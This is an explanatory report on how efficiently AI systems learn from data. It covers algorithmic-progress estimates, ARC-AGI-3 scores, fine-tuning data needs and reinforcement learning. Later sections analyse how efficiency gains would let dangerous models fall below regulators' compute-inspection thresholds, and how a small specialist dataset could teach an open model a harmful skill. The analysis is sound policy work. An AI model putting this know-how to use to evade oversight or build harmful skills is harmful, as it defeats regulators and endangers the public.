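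Contestants choose settings by their loss on the held-out text that also decides the winner, so the latest entries may fit that text slightly better than other text. The effect is probably small because the test has 10 million tokens. Contestants also borrow network designs from researchers who trained on much more data, so contest results can improve quickly without anyone inventing a better technique.

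In the mathematics experiment, the 17.5-fold saving counts only the text added to Llama 3.2, which had already read trillions of tokens.

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) creates new text without using a stronger model to write it. The method finds pairs of related documents in the training set, trains a model to write one document in a pair from the other, and uses that model to write many more. Outside data could still enter at the matching stage if a model trained elsewhere is used to find the pairs.

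The cellular automata that Veitsman and colleagues tried don't have this risk because they contain no human text, but the gains from head starts of that kind were small.

A small training set can also hold unusually useful text. Questions with worked answers, for example, can prepare a model for a test much better than the same number of tokens from random web pages. HRM-Text is a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens. That is 40 tokens per parameter, twice the usual rule of thumb, so the amount of data is unremarkable for a model of its size. A claim that it learns efficiently needs a comparison with an ordinary model trained on the same tokens.

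### Would these gains survive in a frontier model?

Kim and colleagues expect their gain to persist with more data. They tested their recipes on up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the curves all fell at nearly the same rate, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24. If the exponents and the floors are equal, the multiplier is the same at every scale.

However, small errors in those curves matter a great deal at frontier scale. Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times the 200 million in the main experiment. If the curves kept their shape that far, the best recipe's loss would be only about 0.04 lower than the standard recipe's. The fitted loss floors range from 1.89 to 1.96, and a real difference of 0.07 between the two recipes' floors could erase that gain or nearly triple it. The experiments are too small to tell which.

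Compute is the more immediate obstacle, since a company with few chips can't make 256 passes through trillions of tokens. It would get more from the same chips by training a larger model or using text it had left out. This could change. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, while web text grows by 3% a year. If those rates held for four years, companies would have more than 200 times as much compute for each word of text.

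Some investors see commercial value in learning from less data, and are funding better training methods rather than more passes over the same data. Flapping Airplanes, a research lab looking for radically different ways to train AI, raised $180 million in seed funding, according to BitcoinWorld's *Flapping Airplanes AI Lab Reveals Revolutionary Vision for Data-Efficient Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Evidence of technical progress would be a reproducible result on a fixed dataset.

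The extra compute that existing methods need matters less in narrow fields, where datasets are small. A large developer could easily train eight copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens, as in the mathematics experiment, and then distill them into one model. If the scarce text concerned a dangerous skill, the developer could make progress on that skill without any visible change in how efficiently its main model learned from the web.

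## How fast is algorithmic efficiency improving, and how much of the gain is in data?

Experiments on small datasets show how much training could improve. To measure how fast it has improved in practice, researchers compare models from different years and estimate how much less compute the newer ones needed to reach the same performance. Their estimates range from a 1.6-fold to a 60-fold reduction per year. Much of the disagreement arises because they compare different things, and hardly any of the estimates measure the gain in data efficiency separately.

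### Threefold a year, from a scaling law

The best-known figure, about threefold a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 whose developers had reported results on one of three standard collections of text. They then took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and assumed that a newer model behaves as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has:

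N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are the yearly rates at which developers get better at using parameters and data. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so the two rates add up to the growth in compute efficiency.

After testing around 90 versions of this formula, they concluded that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year. Halving times from 2 to 22 months, or yearly gains from 64-fold down to 1.5-fold, also fit the data.

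The method holds the test fixed and infers everything else, which is difficult because developers improved their methods and enlarged their budgets at the same time. The formula also treats all developers in a given year as equally good. Anson Ho, who led the study, has since written in a newsletter for Epoch AI that this assumption is clearly false. He cites Parker Whitfill's argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower, and calls it potentially "quite a devastating" rebuttal.

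From 2014 to 2023, the estimated rate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, but no comparison in the dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. The compute used in large training runs grew about a millionfold over the same period, so the increase in compute probably contributed more to progress than better methods did.

### Sixfold a year, from benchmarks

A lower loss doesn't always make a model more useful. For a second estimate, Ho and colleagues used the capability scale that they had built in 2025 from 38 benchmarks. They wrote a model's capability as

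C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is its training compute, k is the capability gained from extra compute, and b is the quality of the training methods and data. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation share a recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Without that improvement, developers would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute each year for the same gain.

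Only twelve models determine k, four from each of three Llama generations. Using k from the first generation gives an algorithmic efficiency gain of fivefold a year, Llama 2 gives fourfold, and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. The Llama 3.1 estimate is high because k is low in that generation, meaning that extra compute adds little capability, so better methods must explain more of the improvement.

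Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled from larger ones and assumed that k is the same at every scale. On their central estimate, better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year with no growth in compute. That is just over half of the 0.55 units a year that the best models gain.

### Catching up is faster than moving ahead

A company that trains a model to match last year's best model has an easier job than one trying to surpass that model. It knows the goal is achievable, it can copy published methods, and it may be able to train on the older model's answers. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the extra capability that better methods give the most advanced models at a given amount of compute. Frontier progress is harder to measure because it requires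 knowing how well old methods would have worked with amounts of compute that nobody tried them with.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) estimated the catch-up rate for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, he found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute and release dates. A weighted average of the slopes gives almost 60-fold a year, and the median gives 16-fold. His overall estimate, which also draws on earlier studies, is 20-fold a year, and he gives an 80% chance that the rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

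A critic objected that a few inefficient models drive this result. The largest Llama 3.1 model and xAI's Grok 3 seem to have reached their scores by using huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next model at the same level looks extremely efficient by comparison. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the claim that these models were the main cause but still distrusted the method, because the slopes for individual capability levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year.

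Comparing two companies' models released a month apart is a poor way to estimate the field's yearly progress. The Epoch AI newsletter gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a year, that difference would be a 5^12-fold gain in efficiency, or about 244 million-fold.

Distillation also greatly reduces the compute needed to catch up with a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. A company can use distillation only when a stronger model already exists, so it does more to spread dangerous capabilities than to create them. Scher's figure is therefore probably too high to use for warnings about new capabilities at the frontier.

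### Large differences between developers

The estimates so far treat all developers as equally skilled. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, allow skill to vary between developers. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period, developer, and a remainder specific to that model.

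Progress shared by the whole field reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last of three release periods. The midpoints of those two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the reduction was roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the 2024 estimate. On a mathematics test, shared progress reduced the compute needed 11-fold over the same time.

The differences between developers were larger. Small developers would have needed about 61 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same results, but only 2.3 times as much as DeepSeek. Part of Microsoft's lead may come from its Phi models, which were trained on synthetic text. The calculation counts the compute for the Phi models but not for the larger models that generated the text.

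Compute explained 88% of the performance of the top model in the last period, which used about 5,000 times as much compute as the top model in the first. The data end in early 2025, though, and some of the compute figures are outsiders' estimates, which Anthropic has since said were typically too high for its own models.

Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles, even after accounting for compute, release period and developer. So a new model that looks ten times as efficient as the trend predicts would not be very unusual. Someone using this measure as an alarm would need to see the same gain in several models before taking it seriously.

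### Removing innovations one by one

All these estimates infer progress from models that other people trained. Gundlach and colleagues instead took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer, which decides how to adjust the parameters, and the method for telling the model each word's position in the text.

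Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than twofold. If these gains had simply multiplied, the modern design would have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network, but it was only 7.9 times as efficient when measured. Some of the changes evidently fix the same problem, so adding a second one helps less than it would alone.

Even with the published estimates for better datasets and other changes included, the total gain was under 100-fold at small scale, far below 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes and found that the gap between them widened as compute grew. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

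This happens when two designs have different scaling exponents. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is K₁ × C^(−p) for the old design and K₂ × C^(−q) for the new one, where C is compute. Setting the two losses equal gives the saving from switching:

saving = (K₁/K₂)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

If p and q are equal, C drops out and the saving is the same at every scale. If q is larger, the saving grows with the size of the training run. The replaced components barely changed the exponent, so their benefit stays about the same at any model size.

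A second change also brought larger gains at larger scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended that developers use most of any extra compute for larger models and only a little for more data. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that model size and data should grow together. Following the earlier advice wasted almost no compute in small runs but a lot in large ones.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute budgets, switching from the LSTM to the early Transformer reduced the compute needed 352-fold, and the 2022 correction reduced it another 3.7-fold. Everything else they counted contributed about 2.6-fold. These gains multiply to a total of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the two largest changes account for 88% of the total.

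These large numbers are extrapolations. Epoch AI's review notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, about 100,000 times less than a large run in 2023. A slightly different exponent would greatly change the 352-fold figure. Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers, so the LSTM may look worse than it is.

### A smooth line drawn through rare events

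If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the average yearly rate of improvement is a poor predictor of next year's gain. Treating the two large changes in eleven years as random events gives about a 17% chance of another in any given year. New methods would bring much less than the average gain in most years and far more in a few.

The measured trend can still look smooth because compute keeps growing. That growth produces the 63% yearly rise for one modern design when the reference is an LSTM. Compute in notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, and the observed rise fits an exponent 1 − p/q of about 0.35 in the formula above, since 4.1^0.35 is about 1.6. An analyst who saw this rise might think researchers were making steady discoveries when companies were only buying more chips. If compute stopped growing, the curve would flatten even if research continued as before.

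The reverse mistake, overlooking a change that can look ordinary in a small run but will matter greatly in a large one, is more dangerous. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 8-fold in one of the easier comparisons and is an estimated 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. The 2022 correction would have shown no clear benefit at the scales on which the 2020 advice was based. Someone watching small experiments for an early warning could have dismissed both.

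Statistical estimates can't fill this gap. Ho and colleagues (2024) looked for a change of pace by splitting their data at different years. The estimated rate of progress differed sharply before and after 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, but not clearly at any other cutoff. They warn that their method cannot reliably measure progress over short periods or the effect of a single innovation, and an early warning would have to measure both.

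### Better text, better learning or less computation

Developers can lower the compute needed for a given performance by collecting better text, finding a method that learns more from the same text, or finding one that does less arithmetic per token. Only the second makes the learner itself more sample-efficient.

Improving compute efficiency can even increase the amount of data a model needs. The corrected scaling law from earlier sections predicts the same loss for a model with 350 billion parameters trained on about 490 billion tokens as for a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model takes 43% less compute but 2.8 times as much data. The 2022 correction shifted training toward smaller models and more data, so one of the two largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues found came partly from using more data.

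Ho and colleagues' 2024 study seems to show the opposite. When the researchers divided the improvement between pairs of models into its causes, they almost always attributed 0% to better use of parameters, which left better use of data as the only source of algorithmic progress. Better use of data explained 44% of the improvement from a 2012 network to a 2016 LSTM, but only 7% of the improvement from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite this result as a reason to think data may not become a bottleneck.

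The finding that most of the gain is in data rests on one uncertain fit in the 2024 study. Ho now calls it "pretty weak evidence" because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of the gain to parameters. The study also does not show whether models needed less data because they learned better or because the data was better.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate the effects of data and methods. Patel and Han chose one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations per run. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which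 software had filtered for useful text.

Loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different datasets, so Patel and Han used average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, newer datasets reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the six years (1.51-fold a year), and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold (1.24-fold a year).

Using the newest recipe and the newest dataset together improved compute efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. This is only slightly more than the 12-fold gain from data alone, and much less than the 44-fold gain that would result from multiplying it by the 3.7-fold gain from the recipe. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because their effects on benchmark scores roughly add up. But gains that add in benchmark points don't necessarily multiply in compute, so it would be wrong to multiply the two figures.

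The table compares the estimates and how each treats better datasets.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Reported range | Are better datasets included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Yes, mixed with better methods |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Yes, but without known distilled models |
| Scher | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 for his overall estimate | Yes, including distillation |
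| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5-fold, shared gains only | none given per year | Yes, partly as differences between developers |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | none given per year | No |
| Patel and Han | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 | Yes, and also measured separately |

In the last two rows, Gundlach and colleagues attribute most progress to two changes in method, while Patel and Han attribute most of it to data. Both could be right, because Patel and Han start in 2019, when developers had already adopted the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also did not experiment with datasets, and they measured loss, which may not fall much when a developer adds text that helps with exam questions.

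Patel and Han's split may not hold for the largest models either. Careful filtering helps a small model more because it has little capacity to waste, while a large model may do better with a bigger, messier collection. Many newer recipes also have benefits that don't appear in small runs, such as preventing failures when thousands of chips train one model.

### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion by sorting improvements into five kinds. The first is the core learning algorithm, which he estimates has become less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or at most about 30% a year. The second is methods that let models handle long documents, which are important but which he doesn't know how to quantify. The third is engineering for particular chips, which can make a careless first version 20 times faster but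 is limited by the chip's capacity. The fourth is better data, including text from stronger models. The fifth covers changes such as reinforcement learning and tool use, which give models new abilities and are hard to express as efficiency gains.

Byrnes applies this to nanochat, the small public recipe that also serves as the Slowrun's reference. It trains a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, while GPT-2's original training run cost about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data.

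The split is a guess, but the factor of 5 over seven years is 26% a year, close to the 24% that Patel and Han later measured for recipes. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar total. They report that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, and they attribute this to algorithmic progress. By Byrnes's accounting, much of such a fall could come from other sources.

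Byrnes also doubts a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that progress runs at about fourfold a year. He suspects that Amodei counts some improvements twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of chip capacity it uses drops from 60% to 40%. When its engineers bring the share back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But an estimate of its growth in computing power that assumes 60% use of the new chips already includes that gain.

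### Has sample efficiency barely moved?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel doubts that training has recently become much more sample-efficient, and the best public evidence fits that view. Over six years, newer training recipes cut the compute needed on a fixed dataset by a factor of 3.7. If the model and the amount of text shrink in the same proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues' rule implies, the saving in text is the square root of 3.7, or about 1.9-fold. That efficiency gain of 11% a year would close very little of the gap between models and people, which is several orders of magnitude.

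This calculation covers only small models, public recipes and pretraining. It also describes developers who had plenty of text and were trying to save compute. The Slowrun, which *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes as an extreme form of data-limited training, has shown that much larger savings in data are possible when compute is plentiful. But companies with enough text have had little reason to use extra compute to save data.

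The growth of training sets doesn't show how much sample efficiency has improved. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and datasets about 2.5-fold. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, data should grow with the square root of compute, so a fivefold increase in compute calls for about 2.2 times as much data even if learning methods stay the same. Datasets have therefore grown about as fast as they would with no change in sample efficiency. But a company with more sample-efficient methods might well have used just as much text to build a stronger model.

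There are signs that methods have begun to matter more. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge attributes most past progress to data, but he also points to larger changes in model design at DeepSeek and Google and to Muon, a new optimizer that is starting to replace the standard one. He also mentions the success of reinforcement learning, although that depended partly on better data.

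Little is known about how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the leading companies. Cunningham and colleagues count that growth rate among the most important figures the companies could publish. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI could speed up AI research enough to keep accelerating without more chips. It uses a central estimate of 2.5-fold efficiency growth a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The acceleration occurred in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. But this rate concerns the compute needed to run AI researchers, so even a precise figure would not show how much data they need in order to learn.

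### How much warning would a yearly rate give?

Suppose the first model with a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train, and regulators inspect only training runs above 10^25. Once better methods have cut the compute needed tenfold, a developer could train an equally dangerous model without an inspection. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, this takes ln(10)/ln(r) years.

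| Yearly reduction in compute | Time until the model falls below the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 5.1 years |
| 2.1-fold | 3.1 years |
| 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

Because this case involves catching up with an existing model, the shorter times are more relevant, unless its developer keeps others from learning from the model's output. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that governments would have to keep lowering such thresholds, and that training could eventually move to small groups of chips that nobody monitors.

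A sudden improvement would shorten the time regulators have without changing the earlier trend. If efficiency improved threefold a year, regulators would have about 25 months. If someone published a further tenfold improvement after a year, regulators would immediately lose the remaining 13 months.

A faster trend would be harder to notice. If progress sped up from threefold to sixfold a year, the 25 months would shrink to 15. But methods would be only 19% more efficient than under the old trend after three months, and twice as efficient after a year. Models from a single developer can differ 41-fold in efficiency, so analysts would need reliable compute figures for many new models to detect the change soon enough. The leading companies rarely publish those figures.

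## How many examples do AI systems need to learn a new task?

A model that needed trillions of tokens for pretraining may need only a handful of examples to learn a new task, because pretraining narrows down what a new example could mean. Suppose each yes-or-no example rules out half of the rules a learner is still considering. A learner that starts with a million possible rules needs about 20 examples to find the right one, since 2^20 is about a million, but it needs only three if earlier training has left just eight plausible rules. A child who already knows horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from one picture for a similar reason.

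More pretraining data can therefore reduce the number of examples a model needs later. Sample efficiency on new tasks can rise every year even if pretraining itself becomes no more sample-efficient.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning does not change a model's parameters. A leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading the documentation once, but it loses what it learned when the session ends unless it has saved notes.

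The best-known tests of this ability come from AI researcher François Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much skill a system gains across a range of tasks relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses. By this definition, high skill alone isn't evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data. If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at chess, the one who needed fewer games is more intelligent.

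Chollet's first two benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles with a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The winning score in the yearly ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

By Chollet's definition, this is progress only if the solvers didn't rely on much more experience with similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the contest, believes that leading models did have such experience. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that a developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the correct solutions, millions of times over. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's number code for colors, such as 3 for green, although the prompt never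 mentioned the code or the benchmark. A model that solves a puzzle from three examples may therefore have seen many similar puzzles before.

### Counting moves in unfamiliar games

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to make such preparation less useful. It consists of simple games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions and have to discover what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar objects such as keys, so the everyday knowledge that helped people in Dubey and colleagues' game helps little here.

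Scores depend on how many actions an agent takes compared with people. Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. For each level, the human baseline h is the median number of actions among those who finished it, or the higher of the two middle values. If the agent takes a actions, its score for the level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

*VISTA* (2026) gives this formula for the official scorer. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. One that takes ten times as many would get 1%, but the foundation's tests stop an agent at five times the human median.

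Later levels count for more, with weights rising from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. An agent scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%, if it matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as they do on the fourth and fails the fifth. The total for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so very fast play on easy levels can't make up for failing hard ones.

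*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats action efficiency as learning efficiency. But only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think for any length of time before each one. Like the Slowrun, the benchmark rewards using more compute to learn from less data. The best run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set. The foundation paid its human testers at most about $21 a game.

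### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The standard setup lets a model carry forward notes that it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
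| November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July score comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

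These results show that a pretrained model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game with about as little interaction as a person needs. GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. It also did better than a typical person, because when the foundation says people can solve every game, it means only that at least two of the ten testers finished each one.

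The scoring formula may make the improvement look more abrupt than it was. An agent that finished every level with 3.6 times as many actions as people would score 7.8%, while one that took 1.26 times as many would score 62.7%. Cutting the number of actions to about a third could therefore produce the whole rise from July to September. But early models also failed many levels outright, so some of the gain came from finishing more levels.

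The setup matters almost as much as the model, and much of what looks like slow learning may be forgetting. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better, without retraining, when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed old material. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is 34 points more than it scored with maximum effort in the standard setup.

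Early models may also have had trouble seeing the games, which they receive as grids of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores depend on perception rather than planning. The foundation disagrees that perception was the obstacle, citing Opus 4.6's rise from 0% to 97.1% on one game when researchers gave it a specially built setup. But that setup let the model run code on its record of past frames, which could have helped it see as well as plan. If perception was part of the problem, some of the later rise in scores came from reading grids better instead of learning faster.

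The scores don't measure how much data the models needed in pretraining, and they don't show that a model can keep learning over weeks or handle tasks without a clear goal. ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in capabilities but not artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and a definite end. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, is also impressed, and writes in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that the key question is how robust the model's rule-building is outside such games.

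### Fifty examples or five thousand?

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so a new skill lasts beyond one session. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) measured how many examples fine-tuning takes. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 30 tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance, using 50 to 5,000 labeled examples. The model reached human level on some tasks with a few dozen examples but needed thousands for others. On some of the slower tasks, it barely improved at first and then suddenly got much better.

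The model's score on a task before fine-tuning poorly predicted how much data it would need to learn that task. It could need very different amounts for two tasks on which it had scored equally badly.

Je and Raffel's method, published in December 2025, estimates the amount without any fine-tuning on the new task:

1. Run the model on up to 2,500 unlabeled examples and keep the tenth it is least confident about.
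2. Label 32 of those, and calculate how training on each one would change the model's parameters. This change is called the gradient.
3. Compare the gradients in pairs. The similarity is 1 if two examples would push the parameters in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated. Call the median similarity s.
4. Convert s into a data estimate, using a line fitted to other tasks.

A model learns quickly when the examples push it in the same direction, because each one reinforces the others instead of adding something separate to learn.

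For the Llama model, the fitted line was

A = 0.310 + 0.545 × s

Here A is the area under the learning curve, or the average share of the possible improvement that the model has made as the training set grows to 5,000 examples. Je and Raffel put the number of examples, n, on a logarithmic scale, because most of the change happens at small sizes. They then approximate the learning curve as

share of improvement = x^((1 − A)/A), where x = ln(n)/ln(5,000)

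The formula predicts that the model needs about 700 examples to make 70% of the possible improvement on a task with a similarity of 0.21, the average across the 30 tasks. For a task with a similarity of 0.6, it predicts about 95 examples.

The estimates of A were off by 0.086 on average, compared with an error of 0.391 from assuming that every task needs the full 5,000 examples. For a target of 70%, the method led to an average of 219 unnecessary labels per task, while labeling 5,000 examples from the start led to 3,860.

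The method works less well for broad subjects. On two sets of exam questions, one covering 57 subjects and the other from medical entrance exams, the model was still below 75% of human level after 10,000 examples. Users also have to fit a new line for each family of models.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, the most sample-efficient agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. They use it to practice without playing the real game.

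EfficientZero V2, a game-playing agent from 2024, uses its world model to predict the results of several possible actions and spends most of its search on the promising ones. It also reprocesses old experience with its latest model, so it can learn from the same recorded move more than once. On the Atari 100k test, it gets 100,000 actions in each game, or about two hours of play. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human baseline, its mean score was 2.43 and its median 1.29. Very high scores in a few games raised the mean above the median.

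Games such as Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge require long exploration before the player scores, and EfficientZero V2 still does badly at some games of this type. Until the agent finds its first reward by luck, its world model contains no reward for it to plan towards.

Dreamer 4, from 2025, was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded play. It learned to simulate the game from 2,500 hours of recordings of paid players, which included both video and their mouse and keyboard actions, and then practiced inside its own simulation. It beat earlier agents that had used 100 times as much data. In a separate experiment, it had the action records for only 100 of the 2,500 hours and still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions.

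Dreamer 4's sample efficiency depends on what counts as a sample. It took no actions in the real game while learning, but someone playing eight hours a day would need over 300 days to produce the 2,500 hours of video it learned from. The experiment suggests that an AI system might learn a physical skill mainly from plentiful video, with a small amount of labeled practice. Robotics has not reached that point. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not taught AI systems to do complex, open-ended physical work.

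### Why language models make so many attempts

Language models usually learn from real attempts, without a world model to practice in. They make hundreds of attempts or more at each task, partly because of how a common training method called GRPO works. The model attempts the same problem several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If all the attempts fail, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing.

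If the model succeeds with probability p, all G attempts in a group fail with probability (1 − p)^G. On a problem that it solves once in a hundred tries, a group of eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. With 500 attempts, the chance that all fail drops below 1%. The model therefore needs many attempts at a hard problem before it learns anything, whereas a student who gets stuck can read a worked solution.

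Long tasks make this worse because a single pass or fail at the end carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show which step went wrong. Amazon's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* describes web tasks that take up to hundreds of steps and give few rewards, and suggests adding written criticism when the rewards are too sparse to explain a failure. Soatto (2026) argues in *MURPHY* that GRPO suits agents poorly when they have to revise their work after feedback, because it learns from final rewards on isolated answers.

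Companies are now trying to reduce this waste. *Toward sample-efficient agentic post-training* (Golatkar, 2026), published by Amazon Science in November, offers five lessons on helping agents learn more from every training run. One method that Nvidia used to train its Nemotron-3-Super model performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on a software-repair test, with a quarter as many practice turns.

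Developers have had little reason to reduce the number of attempts a system needs in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check answers easily. They have more reason to do so where each attempt requires a laboratory experiment or a robot. Nobody has yet shown a world model general enough to cover everything that language models do. With such a model, systems could need far fewer real attempts, although each attempt would probably take much more compute.

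### Could a small specialist dataset be enough for misuse?

For misuse, the number of examples needed to learn a new task probably matters more than pretraining efficiency. Few groups can pretrain a large model, but many can download one already trained on trillions of tokens and fine-tune it, or put specialist documents in the prompt. If 50 good examples are enough to teach the model a harmful skill, someone who wants to misuse it needs a small specialist dataset more than a data center.

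Learners of this kind don't need much hardware either. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) compressed an open 176-billion-parameter model to run on a single graphics card. The model scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 contest's public leaderboard in nine hours, learning each game only through its prompt and the files it wrote. In March, the best closed model had scored 0.5%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the contest uses different games and Frieder designed the system for it, but they still suggest that few-example learning can spread quickly.

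AWS AI Labs' *Customizing multiturn AI agents with reinforcement learning* reports that reinforcement learning greatly improved the success rates of personal assistants and agents that look up information, even with relatively little training data.

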